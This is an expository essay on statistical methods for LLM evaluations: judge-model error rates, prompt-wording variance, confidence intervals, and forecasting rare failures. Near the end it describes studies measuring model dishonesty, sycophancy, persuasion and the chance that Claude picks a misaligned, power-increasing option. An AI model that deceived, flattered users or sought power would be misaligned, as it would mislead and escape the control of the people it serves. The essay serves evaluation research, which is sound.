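Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, point out that using a judge to remove one kind of prompt sensitivity may introduce another, because the judge also follows a prompt. They gave 25 judges 880 items from datasets with human labels. Each item came with two differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", which both asked for yes or no. They also ran each instruction twice so that they could subtract ordinary variation between runs.

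Rewording the instruction lowered a judge model's agreement with itself by an average of 5.7 percentage points when it judged factual accuracy and 18.1 points when it rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The average drop was 3.4 points when the judge chose between two passages and 4.5 points when it chose between two responses. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 2 points as a meaningful difference. After they allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the effects on factual accuracy and coherence were clearly larger than that. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating every time they repeated an instruction, but only 67% of the time when they reworded it.

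No independent person or model checked whether the paired instructions ask for the same judgement, so some of the loss may reflect small differences in meaning. An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, included an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers. The size of the effect also varies with the task. Comparing a short answer with a reference, as the judge did for Hua and colleagues, is much easier than rating coherence, so these results cast little doubt on their findings on multiple-choice questions, but matter more for studies of open-ended writing.

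*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two judges that picked the better of two responses to each of ten questions. With 20 trials per prompt, switching to an equivalent judging prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. The sample is tiny, but the repeated trials make it unlikely that all five changes were due to chance.

The wording of the judge's prompt can also change the type of mistakes the judge makes without much effect on how many it makes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten recent models judged 600 answers to very hard questions, with three lengths of prompt and two levels of reasoning effort. Average accuracy was 96.5%. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. For 553 of the 600 answers, the "true" label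 was the verdict that at least 90% of the judge designs had agreed on. The accuracy figure therefore partly measures agreement between judges, and is weaker evidence than the change in the type of error.

A slightly strict or lenient judging instruction does limited harm if a study uses the same judge and instruction for every condition. It becomes a serious problem when one prompt variant produces more responses that are hard for the judge to score.

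### How unequal errors create a prompt effect

Let p be the true share of responses that show a behaviour, such as compliance with a harmful request. Let FP be the share of the other responses that the judge wrongly counts as compliant, and FN the share of compliant responses that it misses. The judge then reports

Measured rate = (1 − FN) × p + FP × (1 − p)

If the judge's false positive rate (FP) and false negative rate (FN) are the same in both conditions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − FP − FN). In that case, a judge that does better than chance can make an effect look smaller but can't create one. If the error rates differ between conditions, the judge can produce a measured difference where no true difference exists.

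Suppose a model complies with 300 of 1,000 requests, whether or not they include an appeal to authority. The judge correctly labels 95% of the compliant responses in both conditions. But with the appeal, the model discusses the chemistry for longer before refusing, so the judge labels 12% of the refusals as compliant, compared with 2% without it.

| | Control | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|
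| Compliant responses, correctly counted | 285 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Refusals, wrongly counted as compliant | 14 of 700 | 84 of 700 |
| Measured compliance | 29.9% | 36.9% |

The study would report a highly significant rise of 7 points, with a standard error of 2.1. Running more conversations would only make the false result look more certain. The judge's overall accuracy is 93.6%, which many researchers would consider good enough.

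A small difference in a judge's error rate between two versions of a system can also hide a real effect. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a change to a system raises the true pass rate by 2.0 points, to 65%. The judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a good response from the new version, which lowers that version's score by about 2 points (3% of 65%). Combined with the judge's other errors, this makes the improvement appear as a loss of 0.25 points.

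#### A measured case

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found this kind of distortion in an experiment on false claims. Six models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, then received follow-up prompts that put different kinds of pressure on them. To measure how often the models made unsupported claims, Crayton labelled the responses using fixed rules, with a model judge for ambiguous cases, and compared these labels with those of another language model, Mistral Large 3.

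On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.916. But its false-positive rate was 2.6% with one prompt and 33.3% with another. The 33.3% figure comes from only 21 responses, and the overall difference among the six prompts was not statistically significant.

Scoring the same 300 combinations of model and question under several prompts gives better evidence. One prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, and a neutral one asked it to reconsider. With the automatic scorer, the rate of false claims was 9.3 points higher under the first prompt. With Mistral's labels, it was 2.3 points higher, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 7.8. The automatic scorer's estimate was therefore 7.0 points higher than Mistral's (1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction under Mistral's labels, though one fell from 11.3 to 7.0 points. A second language model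 gave labels close to Mistral's, but no person checked any of them. The results therefore show that the choice of scorer changes the measured effect, but not which scorer is right.

### How to validate a judge

Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis which found that fewer than 8% of text-generation studies with a model judge explicitly checked it against people. Even those that do often report only one overall accuracy. A check for a prompt study needs to follow its comparisons:

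1. Draw responses at random from every condition, using the same items in each.
2. Have people label them without knowing the condition or the judge's verdict. At least two people should label some of the same responses, so that the study can report how often they disagree.
3. Calculate the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates separately for each condition, with confidence intervals.
4. Score the same responses with a second judge from another company.
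5. Compare the size of the prompt effect under the human labels, the first judge and the second judge.

Drawing the sample at random matters because researchers often check the cases that look difficult. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of only 0.67 on a sample with extra difficult cases. Such a sample helps find faults, but it can't show how accurate the scorer is over the whole study.

Using the same items for every prompt also helps to explain why a judge's error rates differ between prompts. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between errors that come from the mix of tasks and errors tied to the system being judged. If one prompt helps a model to solve problems whose solutions are harder to recognise, the judge will miss more correct answers under that prompt, even if it treats all answers to the same problem alike. Comparing error rates on the same items across prompts shows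 whether this is the cause.

Checking every condition takes many labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference takes about 292 true negatives per condition when false-positive rates are around 20–30%. In the second persuasion study, people checked 70 conversations. If divided evenly among the study's 14 prompts, that would be only five per prompt, which is too few to compare error rates between prompts.

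A second judge is cheaper than hundreds of human labels, and a large disagreement between the two judges is a useful warning. Agreement is less informative, because judges often make the same mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models, used together as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges put it behind, by 12.7 and 11.5 points.

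#### Correcting the scores

With a labelled sample, researchers can also try to correct the judge's results, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Solving the formula above for the true rate gives

p = (measured rate − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

In the invented example, the correction gives 30% in both conditions if the researchers use each condition's own error rates. If they instead use the average false-positive rate of 7% for both, the false effect grows from 7.0 to 8.0 points, because the correction divides the difference by 0.88. With a poor judge, the divisor is smaller, so the false effect grows more. When Fiedler applied shared error rates to the biology comparison, Gemma 3's apparent deficit grew from 12.7 to 33 points with one judge and from 11.5 to 22 with the other.

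Separate error rates avoid this bias but need a lot of data. Crayton estimated them from 48 labelled responses per condition, and the corrected effect for one comparison was 3.2 points (interval −14.6 to 19.7). Mistral's labels for the same 300 combinations of model and question under both prompts gave a much more precise estimate of this effect, 7.0 points (interval 2.1 to 11.8). When researchers can label the same items in both conditions, comparing those labels directly is better than correcting the scores.

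Researchers can avoid part of the problem by having a program check the outcomes it can and leaving only the rest to a judge, as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena did. For outcomes that need a judge, they can at least calculate how much the judge's error rates would have to differ between conditions to explain the result. If the treatment in the first persuasion study had no real effect, the judge would have had to miscount refusals 58 points more often in the treatment condition than in the control to produce the 39-point rise, which is hard to believe. For the second study's 16-point rise, a gap of 25 points would be enough. That is also very large, but smaller than the gap between the two most extreme prompts in Crayton's sample.

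## Separating the effect of wording from difficulty and chance

Even with a perfect scorer, researchers would still have to explain why scores differ between responses. A model may get a question wrong because the question is hard for it, because the wording suits it badly, or because it happened to pick an unlikely word early in its response. Statisticians separate these causes by splitting the variance of the scores into parts, which requires several wordings of each question and several runs of each wording.

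### Variance between items and within them

Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Let Y be a single score, pⱼ the model's average over all variants of item j, and p its average over everything. The distance of any score from the overall average has two parts:

Y − p = (Y − pⱼ) + (pⱼ − p)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all the scores gives the total variance on the left. On the right, it gives the average of (Y − pⱼ)², the average of (pⱼ − p)² and a cross term. The cross term is zero, because an item's deviations from its own average always sum to zero. So

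Total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

The first part reflects how much harder some items are than others for this model, and the second reflects how much the results differ among variants of the same item. In this invented example, a model answers four items in five variants each.

| Item | Correct out of 5 | Average | Squared distance from 0.55 | Variance within the item |
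|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.2025 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.0225 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.3025 | 0 |
| Average | 2.75 | 0.55 | 0.1475 | 0.10 |

The total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, of which 0.1475 is between items and 0.10, or about 40%, is within items.

For right-or-wrong scores, the total variance is always p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. Two tasks with the same accuracy therefore have the same total variance, but the split between variance within questions and variance between questions may differ. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, gives the example of a set of models that averaged about 83% on two BIG-bench Hard tasks. The models were more consistent on each question in word problems about tables than in a task about valid and invalid arguments, but their results differed more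 from question to question.

The share between items, 60% in the example, is also called the reliability of a single variant, because it measures how well results from one variant show which items are hard for the model. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), this reliability was at most 0.65 for every model, so the questions a model gets wrong with one prompt don't reliably show what it can't do. Averaging over 32 prompt configurations raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

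The percentage within items also depends on which items a benchmark contains. Without item 4, which the model always gets wrong, the percentage would rise from 40% to 68%, even though the model's behaviour on the other three items would be unchanged. Sadrieh therefore counts only items that a model answers correctly with at least one template, so that a model doesn't look stable just because it fails consistently. This helps, but more items qualify as templates are added, and a multiple-choice item can qualify through a lucky guess.

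### Why a study needs repeated runs

The variance within items reflects chance as well as wording. In the example, the model answered item 3 correctly with two of the five variants. It might always succeed with those two wordings and always fail with the other three, or it might have a 40% chance of success with every wording. One run per variant can't distinguish these cases. With ten runs of each variant, the model would get ten right answers with two of the variants and none with the others in the first case, and about four with each variant in the second.

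An appendix to *Brittlebench* splits the variance into three parts to allow for this:

Total variance = variance from difficulty + variance from wording + variance from chance

Suppose the model's true success rates on item 3 are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 with the five variants. The variance of these rates around their average of 0.4 is 0.112, which is the effect of wording. Chance adds the average of rate × (1 − rate), which is 0.128. Together they make up the 0.24 in the table, so a study with one run per variant would make the effect of wording look more than twice as large as it is.

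Running each prompt twice is enough to estimate the overall variance due to chance. Two runs of a prompt with success rate q disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so half the rate of disagreement estimates this variance. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that without repeated runs, researchers cannot separate chance from interactions between model and item. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with a single response per prompt may therefore overestimate the effects of prompts.

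Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the chance variation, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the model will be used at that temperature. In his example, the model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly when that probability is above one half and always incorrectly otherwise, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. This can also exaggerate the effect of wording, because a change in wording that lowers the probability from just above one half to just below it lowers the expected score on that question from 1 to 0.

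### Why more items can't make up for a single template

Some templates raise or lower scores on most items. If a study uses only one template, its effect is the same in every response, so testing more items doesn't average it out. Suppose the variance is 0.12 between items, 0.004 between templates, and 0.12 for everything left over, which includes both chance and templates that help on some items and hurt on others. With N items, V templates and one run of each combination,

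Standard error = √( 0.12/N + 0.004/V + 0.12/(N × V) )

| Items | Templates | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 8.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 3.8 points |

Using ten times as many items reduces the standard error by only 1.5 points. Even with infinitely many items, the error would still be 6.3 points, the square root of 0.004. Repeating one template 20 times on 100 items would take as much compute as the third design but leave a standard error of at least 7.3 points.

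If items are plentiful, a researcher can improve on the third design with the same 2,000 runs by giving each of 2,000 items one of the 20 templates, chosen at random. This lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. This design is good for estimating an average score, but it can't show which answers change with the wording, because each item has only one wording.

A confidence interval that ignores the template gets narrower as items are added, but it centres on the wrong value. Messing (2026) simulated this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using model judges that scored matches from Chatbot Arena. Intervals based on one judge and one judging prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, the nominal 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

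Some benchmarks state this limitation. *GYROval* (2026), which tests models' cultural values on 225 short scenarios, reports intervals that account only for the choice of scenarios and states that it did not test other wordings. Readers can therefore tell that the true uncertainty is larger, but not by how much.

#### Comparing two models

The problem is smaller when researchers compare two models with the same template. If the template lowers both models' scores by 5 points, the difference between them stays the same. An error remains only if the template suits one model better than the other, as many templates did in the study by Mizrahi and colleagues.

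Messing measured such an effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by treating six harnesses (the system prompt, tools and software around the model) as prompt variants. How well a harness suited a particular model varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these deviations are independent, they alone add a margin of error of nearly 10 points to the gap between two models tested with one harness. The leaderboard's own intervals, which reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When harness variance was included, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. However, harnesses differ in more than wording, and a company that will use only one harness doesn't need an interval that covers the others.

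### Deciding what to spend runs on

To plan a study, researchers can run a small pilot that tests every item with every prompt variant, estimate each part of the variance, and then calculate the standard error that different designs would give before choosing one. PromptEval addresses the different problem of estimating every template's score from a few runs.

The best use of a budget depends on the task. Messing ran MMLU with four prompt variants, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score, while all prompt-related terms together accounted for 2.7%. The best plan was therefore to use every available question before adding prompts. For the same money, running each question three times with one prompt gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as under that plan.

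That 2.7% depends on which prompts are in the pool. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this variant. Including it and scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of variance to 70%, and a scoring fault in one template would have been the largest source of variance. Before reporting a large effect of wording, researchers should check whether removing any single variant makes most of it disappear.

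On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge mattered far more than the items or the wording of the judging prompt. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each halved the projected standard error but required nine times as many judgments. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would have reduced the error only slightly further and required 120 times as many judgments as the original design.

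#### When repeats are worth the money

Repeating the same prompt is usually a poor way to measure one model's average score. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, running each question a second time reduces the variance of the average by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it. Unlimited repeats would reduce it by only two thirds.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found repeated runs much more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect of difficulty, but not the effect of chance. In Wang's data, chance usually caused more of the remaining variance than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a difference between two typical models had to reach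 about 11 points to be significant if researchers ignored that both had answered the same questions. When they compared the models question by question and averaged over many runs, 2 to 4 points were enough.

Miller and Wang both keep the prompt fixed, so their calculations show how precisely researchers can measure a model with that prompt. Repeats can also help a study that compares two wordings on the same items, because subtracting one wording's score from the other's removes much of the variation due to item difficulty and leaves the variation due to chance, which repeats reduce.

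### How much do small changes lower accuracy?

The October 2026 revision of *Brittlebench* covers 15 ways of altering a prompt without changing the right answer:

- Six change the words themselves, for example by adding typos, deleting short common words or inserting spaces.
- Three pad the start and end of the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks.
- Three add context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
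- Three paraphrase the question.

The tests used six multiple-choice benchmarks and eight models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families.

The headline result, a drop in accuracy of up to about 21%, comes from one small model. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%, a fall of 21.6 percentage points to roughly the level of guessing. When the prompt also contained solved examples, accuracy with the added quotation marks was 10.7%, so far below guessing that many responses probably contained no answer in the required format. Some other drops were larger. With solved examples in the prompt, the same quotation marks lowered the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model by 27.3 points. In separate tests on HumanEval, altered words lowered the score of Llama 3.3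 70B by 45.7 points, mainly because it copied the errors into its code, which then failed to run.

#### Results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5

For each kind of change, *Brittlebench* highlights the variant with the largest drop. The following table also shows the average drop across all variants of that kind, calculated from the detailed results. Drops are in percentage points from baselines of 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 74.0% for GPT-5, and a negative number is an improvement.

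| Kind of change | Variants | Claude, average | Claude, worst | GPT-5, average | GPT-5, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered words or spacing | 6 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| Padding | 3 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Added context | 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

Picking the worst variant makes harmless changes look damaging. Padding improved Claude's accuracy slightly on average, but the published figure, for the worst variant, is a drop of 1.9 points. Messing estimates this kind of inflation by multiplying the standard deviation of the noise by the expected maximum of as many standard normal values as there are variants, which is about 0.85 for three variants and 1.27 for six. If the noise had a standard deviation of about 1 point, the worst of six variants would show a drop of about 1.3 points even if none of them had any effect. This is too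 small to explain Claude's 6.5-point drop from runs of extra spaces or GPT-5's 9.3-point drop from typos, but it could explain much of the apparent effect of padding and added context on Claude.

The results for GPT-5 are harder to interpret. Ten different changes, from a paraphrase to spaces around punctuation, each lowered its accuracy by 3.5 to 5.7 points. Such similar drops may have a common cause, perhaps something in how the tests were set up. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning and had a lower baseline than a four-billion-parameter Qwen model (75.7%), so its scores probably understate what it can do with normal settings. Repeated runs of the baseline and each variant would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

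Having Claude reason before answering raised its accuracy but made Claude only slightly more robust to changes in wording. The most damaging word-level changes lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it.

#### Did the questions keep their meaning?

GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions altered in the four ways most likely to damage their meaning, and judged that only five had lost information needed for the answer. But people who labelled a sample of the same kinds of question agreed with GPT-5 on only 94% of them. If GPT-5 rejected almost none of that sample either, people must have thought that about 6% had lost something important. A model that could only guess on 6% of the questions would score about 3 points lower, which is a large part of the 4.3 points that Claude lost because of typos.

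The typos were also heavier than most users would make, since the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of being altered. The drops therefore show the effect of badly corrupted text, and are weak evidence of how an occasional typo affects a model.

#### Rankings and the share due to wording

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how much the ranking changed. Swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking of six lowers the Spearman rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. Without solved examples in the prompt, the average correlation with the original ranking was between 0.80 and 0.91 for 13 of the 15 changes, equivalent to about two to four such swaps. The other two changes, padding with quotation marks and padding with line breaks, disturbed the ranking much more, with average correlations of 0.67 and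 0.63.

*Brittlebench* attributes about half of the variance in most open-weight models' results, and over a quarter in the commercial models' results, to the altered prompts. Each altered question got only one response, so these shares include chance variation, and the paper treats them as upper bounds. The published confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, so they don't show how much of each share is due to chance.

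On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance was within items. The paper suggests that models have nearly mastered these benchmarks and now differ mainly in robustness. This is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA's questions are difficult for most of the models tested. Frequent guessing could also explain the result, because a model that is nearly undecided between two options may switch after any small change.

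### A small study of alignment evaluations

Most of these studies measure accuracy. In 2026, participants in ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, tested whether rewording also affects alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as dishonesty. They had five days and spent about $80 on the final tests. They gave 14 models 26 variations of each base prompt, from changes of format to changes of tone. The three evaluations measured honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

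The participants expected that larger models would be more stable and that deeper changes would have stronger effects, but they found neither pattern. The effects differed between models and between evaluations. The main exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently increased sycophancy. The increase was larger in weaker models, though much of this relationship depended on a few older Llama models.

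The study had only two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion, and three for sycophancy. Each base prompt got 20 runs and each variation got four. Two base prompts therefore give 40 responses for the baseline and eight for a variation. If a model is dishonest half the time, the standard error of the difference is about 19 points, and an effect would have to reach about 38 points to be significant. Smaller effects could easily show up in one model and not in another by chance, so the inconsistent results are weak evidence that the effects themselves are inconsistent.

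Averaging over 14 models reduces the standard error to about 5 points, which is enough to detect a fairly large effect that most of the models share. But averaging over models doesn't help with generalising to other requests. If a variation raised dishonesty by 10 points on one base prompt and 20 on the other, the 95% interval for the average effect over similar prompts would run from −49 to 79 points, because two prompts are too few to estimate reliably how much the effect varies between prompts.

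The study can show that particular rewordings changed how some models responded to these seven prompts, but not how sensitive alignment evaluations are in general, or that capability makes no difference. A follow-up would gain more from 50 base prompts with a few runs each than from hundreds of extra runs of the same seven.

### Choosing an analysis

#### Clustered standard errors

The usual formula for a standard error assumes that every response is independent. Responses to variants of the same item aren't, and clustered standard errors correct for this by treating each item's responses as a group. If sᵢⱼ is the score of response i to item j, s̄ the overall average and n the number of responses, then, apart from a small correction,

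Clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σⱼ (Σᵢ (sᵢⱼ − s̄))² )

The inner sum adds up an item's deviations from the average. If they mostly have the same sign, they accumulate and the standard error grows. In the example with four items, the usual formula gives a standard error of 11 points and the clustered one gives 19. Four clusters are far too few for a real study, so the example only illustrates the difference. The correction serves the same purpose as the design effect described earlier, but uses the scores directly.

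Miller applied the formula to benchmarks that contain related questions. It roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which has the same questions in ten languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error by only 10%.

Clustered standard errors suit a study that has many independent groups and needs one reliable interval for an average or a difference. They require few assumptions about the data. But clustering by item accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of items. To generalise to other wordings, researchers must also account for the correlation between responses that share a template, and three templates are too few groups for clustered errors to do this.

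#### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates several sources of variation at once. For right-or-wrong scores, it can take the form

log-odds of a correct answer = overall level + item effect + template effect + item–template interaction

This resembles the formula behind PromptEval but includes an interaction and treats the effects as random draws, so the analysis estimates how much items and templates vary in general. Researchers need repeated runs to separate the interaction from chance.

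Effects can also be treated as fixed, when researchers care about the particular values they tested. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, treated format choices as fixed and the combinations of model and dataset as random. Capital letters as option labels raised accuracy by 6 points compared with lower-case ones, and double brackets lowered it by 6 points compared with single ones. Fixed effects suit format choices because a developer can choose capital letters and get the same format that was tested.

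There are countless polite phrases, so a test of one doesn't show the effect of politeness itself. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies a warning that the psychologist Herbert Clark gave in 1973. Two experimenters could compare nouns with verbs using different random sets of words and get significant results in opposite directions. Each result would be right about the words tested, but neither would hold for nouns and verbs in general.

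Mixed models are useful when items and templates are crossed, when some combinations are missing, or when researchers want to know which source of variation is largest, but they require more assumptions about how the effects are distributed. NIST found that well-specified mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages for 22 language models on three benchmarks, and that researchers can check some of the assumptions.

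A handful of templates still gives only a rough estimate of how much template effects vary. If the effects are roughly normal and are measured exactly, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate from three templates. With 20 templates, the range narrows to about three quarters to one and a half times the estimate.

#### Many comparisons

At the 5% level, about one test in 20 will look significant when there is no effect. In the ARENA project, comparing every variation with the baseline for every model and evaluation would take 14 × 26 × 3 = 1,092 tests, which would produce about 55 false positives if rewording had no effect.

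The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.05/1,092, or about 0.00005. It limits the chance of even one false positive, which is sensible when each result will support a separate public claim, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Researchers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank/m, and count that one and all smaller ones as significant. With p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.2, two results are significant under Bonferroni and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. The second method suits a search for promising prompts that researchers will test again on new items.

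A study with one main comparison, chosen in advance, needs neither correction. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate clustered and paired standard errors and correct for many comparisons. But correcting for many comparisons can't fix p-values that are wrong because the analysis treated repeated runs of one wording as independent tests.

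## Using prompt studies and benchmarks together

A benchmark of a few hundred items has several advantages over a study with a million runs. Its items have known answers, which people can check by hand. It costs little, so a developer can repeat it on each new version of a model. Differences between models are also easier to interpret than in a competition, because every model gets the same items, prompts and scoring.

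A large prompt study is better than a benchmark for questions that involve many wordings. It can show whether a result holds when people phrase a request differently, and whether one feature of a prompt changes the effect of another. It may also catch failures that occur once in 10,000 prompts. If the prompts come from logs or competitions, they include what people try after a first attempt fails.

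### Predicting behaviour after release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared a small set of difficult prompts with a large sample of ordinary ones. The difficult prompts came from real conversations in which OpenAI's models had misbehaved. For the ordinary sample, they took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They used the share of responses that showed each kind of misbehaviour as their forecast of its rate after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

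When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of cases. The difficult prompts predicted it correctly in 54%, which is close to chance. This may be because those prompts come from cases where older models failed, and a new model can improve on them while getting worse on ordinary prompts.

The same automatic graders scored the responses before and after release, so the study shows how well the method predicts the graders' scores, including any consistent mistakes they make. For GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In the worst case, it predicted 1.7 instances of a misbehaviour per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real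 one.

Developers still need difficult prompts to test for dangers that are too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary use.

### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a model fails on a share p of prompts. The formula for at least one right answer in several runs also gives the chance of at least one failure in n independent prompts:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 1,000, a test with 300 prompts has only a 26% chance of catching a failure. The same formula gives the highest rate that is compatible with a clean result. At 95% confidence, this is the rate at which 300 prompts would produce no failures 5% of the time:

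(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a model passes all 300 prompts in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. For larger tests with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. A developer would need about three million prompts without a failure to lower the limit to one failure per million uses.

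The calculation assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from the population of later uses. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings of each of 30 requests, and all rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent observations and the limit rises to about 9.5%.

Independence also matters for predicting failures in use. Suppose 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. The chance of at least one failure is 63% if 100 people each send a different prompt, but only 1% if one person sends the same prompt 100 times.

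### Forecasting rare failures

A prompt that gets a safe response may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to forecast failures that a test is too small to catch. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of prompts, for example 1,000, from the same population as later use.
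2. Estimate each prompt's failure probability, p. One way is to run the prompt many times and count the failures. A cheaper way is to calculate, from the token probabilities, how likely the model is to write one particular harmful sentence.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p but has no upper or lower limit.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
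5. Extend the line to more prompts. For n prompts, set S to 1/n, which gives a highest score of about ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert this score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A straight line in these units means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. In the invented example below, the factor is two thirds. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts, and the rest are forecasts.

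| One prompt in | −log p | Failure probability of that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |

Running each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably produce no failures, but the worst of a million prompts would produce a failure about a quarter of the time.

The method can also forecast the chance that at least one of n prompts fails when each runs once. This chance is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), the earlier formula with a separate probability for each prompt. It can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. For example, if 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

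#### Reported accuracy

In the main test, a variant of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests about dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues measured the failure probabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

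Across all the sample sizes tested, the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny.

The probabilities were so low partly because most of the experiments measured the chance of one exact sentence, and a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues ran prompts at least 100 times each on Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any response that contained a key term. About three quarters of the time, they correctly predicted whether the highest failure probability would exceed 50%.

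Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, also covers forecasts of how likely Claude was to choose a misaligned option, such as one that increased its power, under different system prompts. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. The advantage was much smaller when no system prompt in the test made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

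#### When the forecast fails

Jones and colleagues assume that the tested prompts come from the same population as later ones, and that users don't adapt to the model. Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to billions would require the line to stay accurate over a much wider range.

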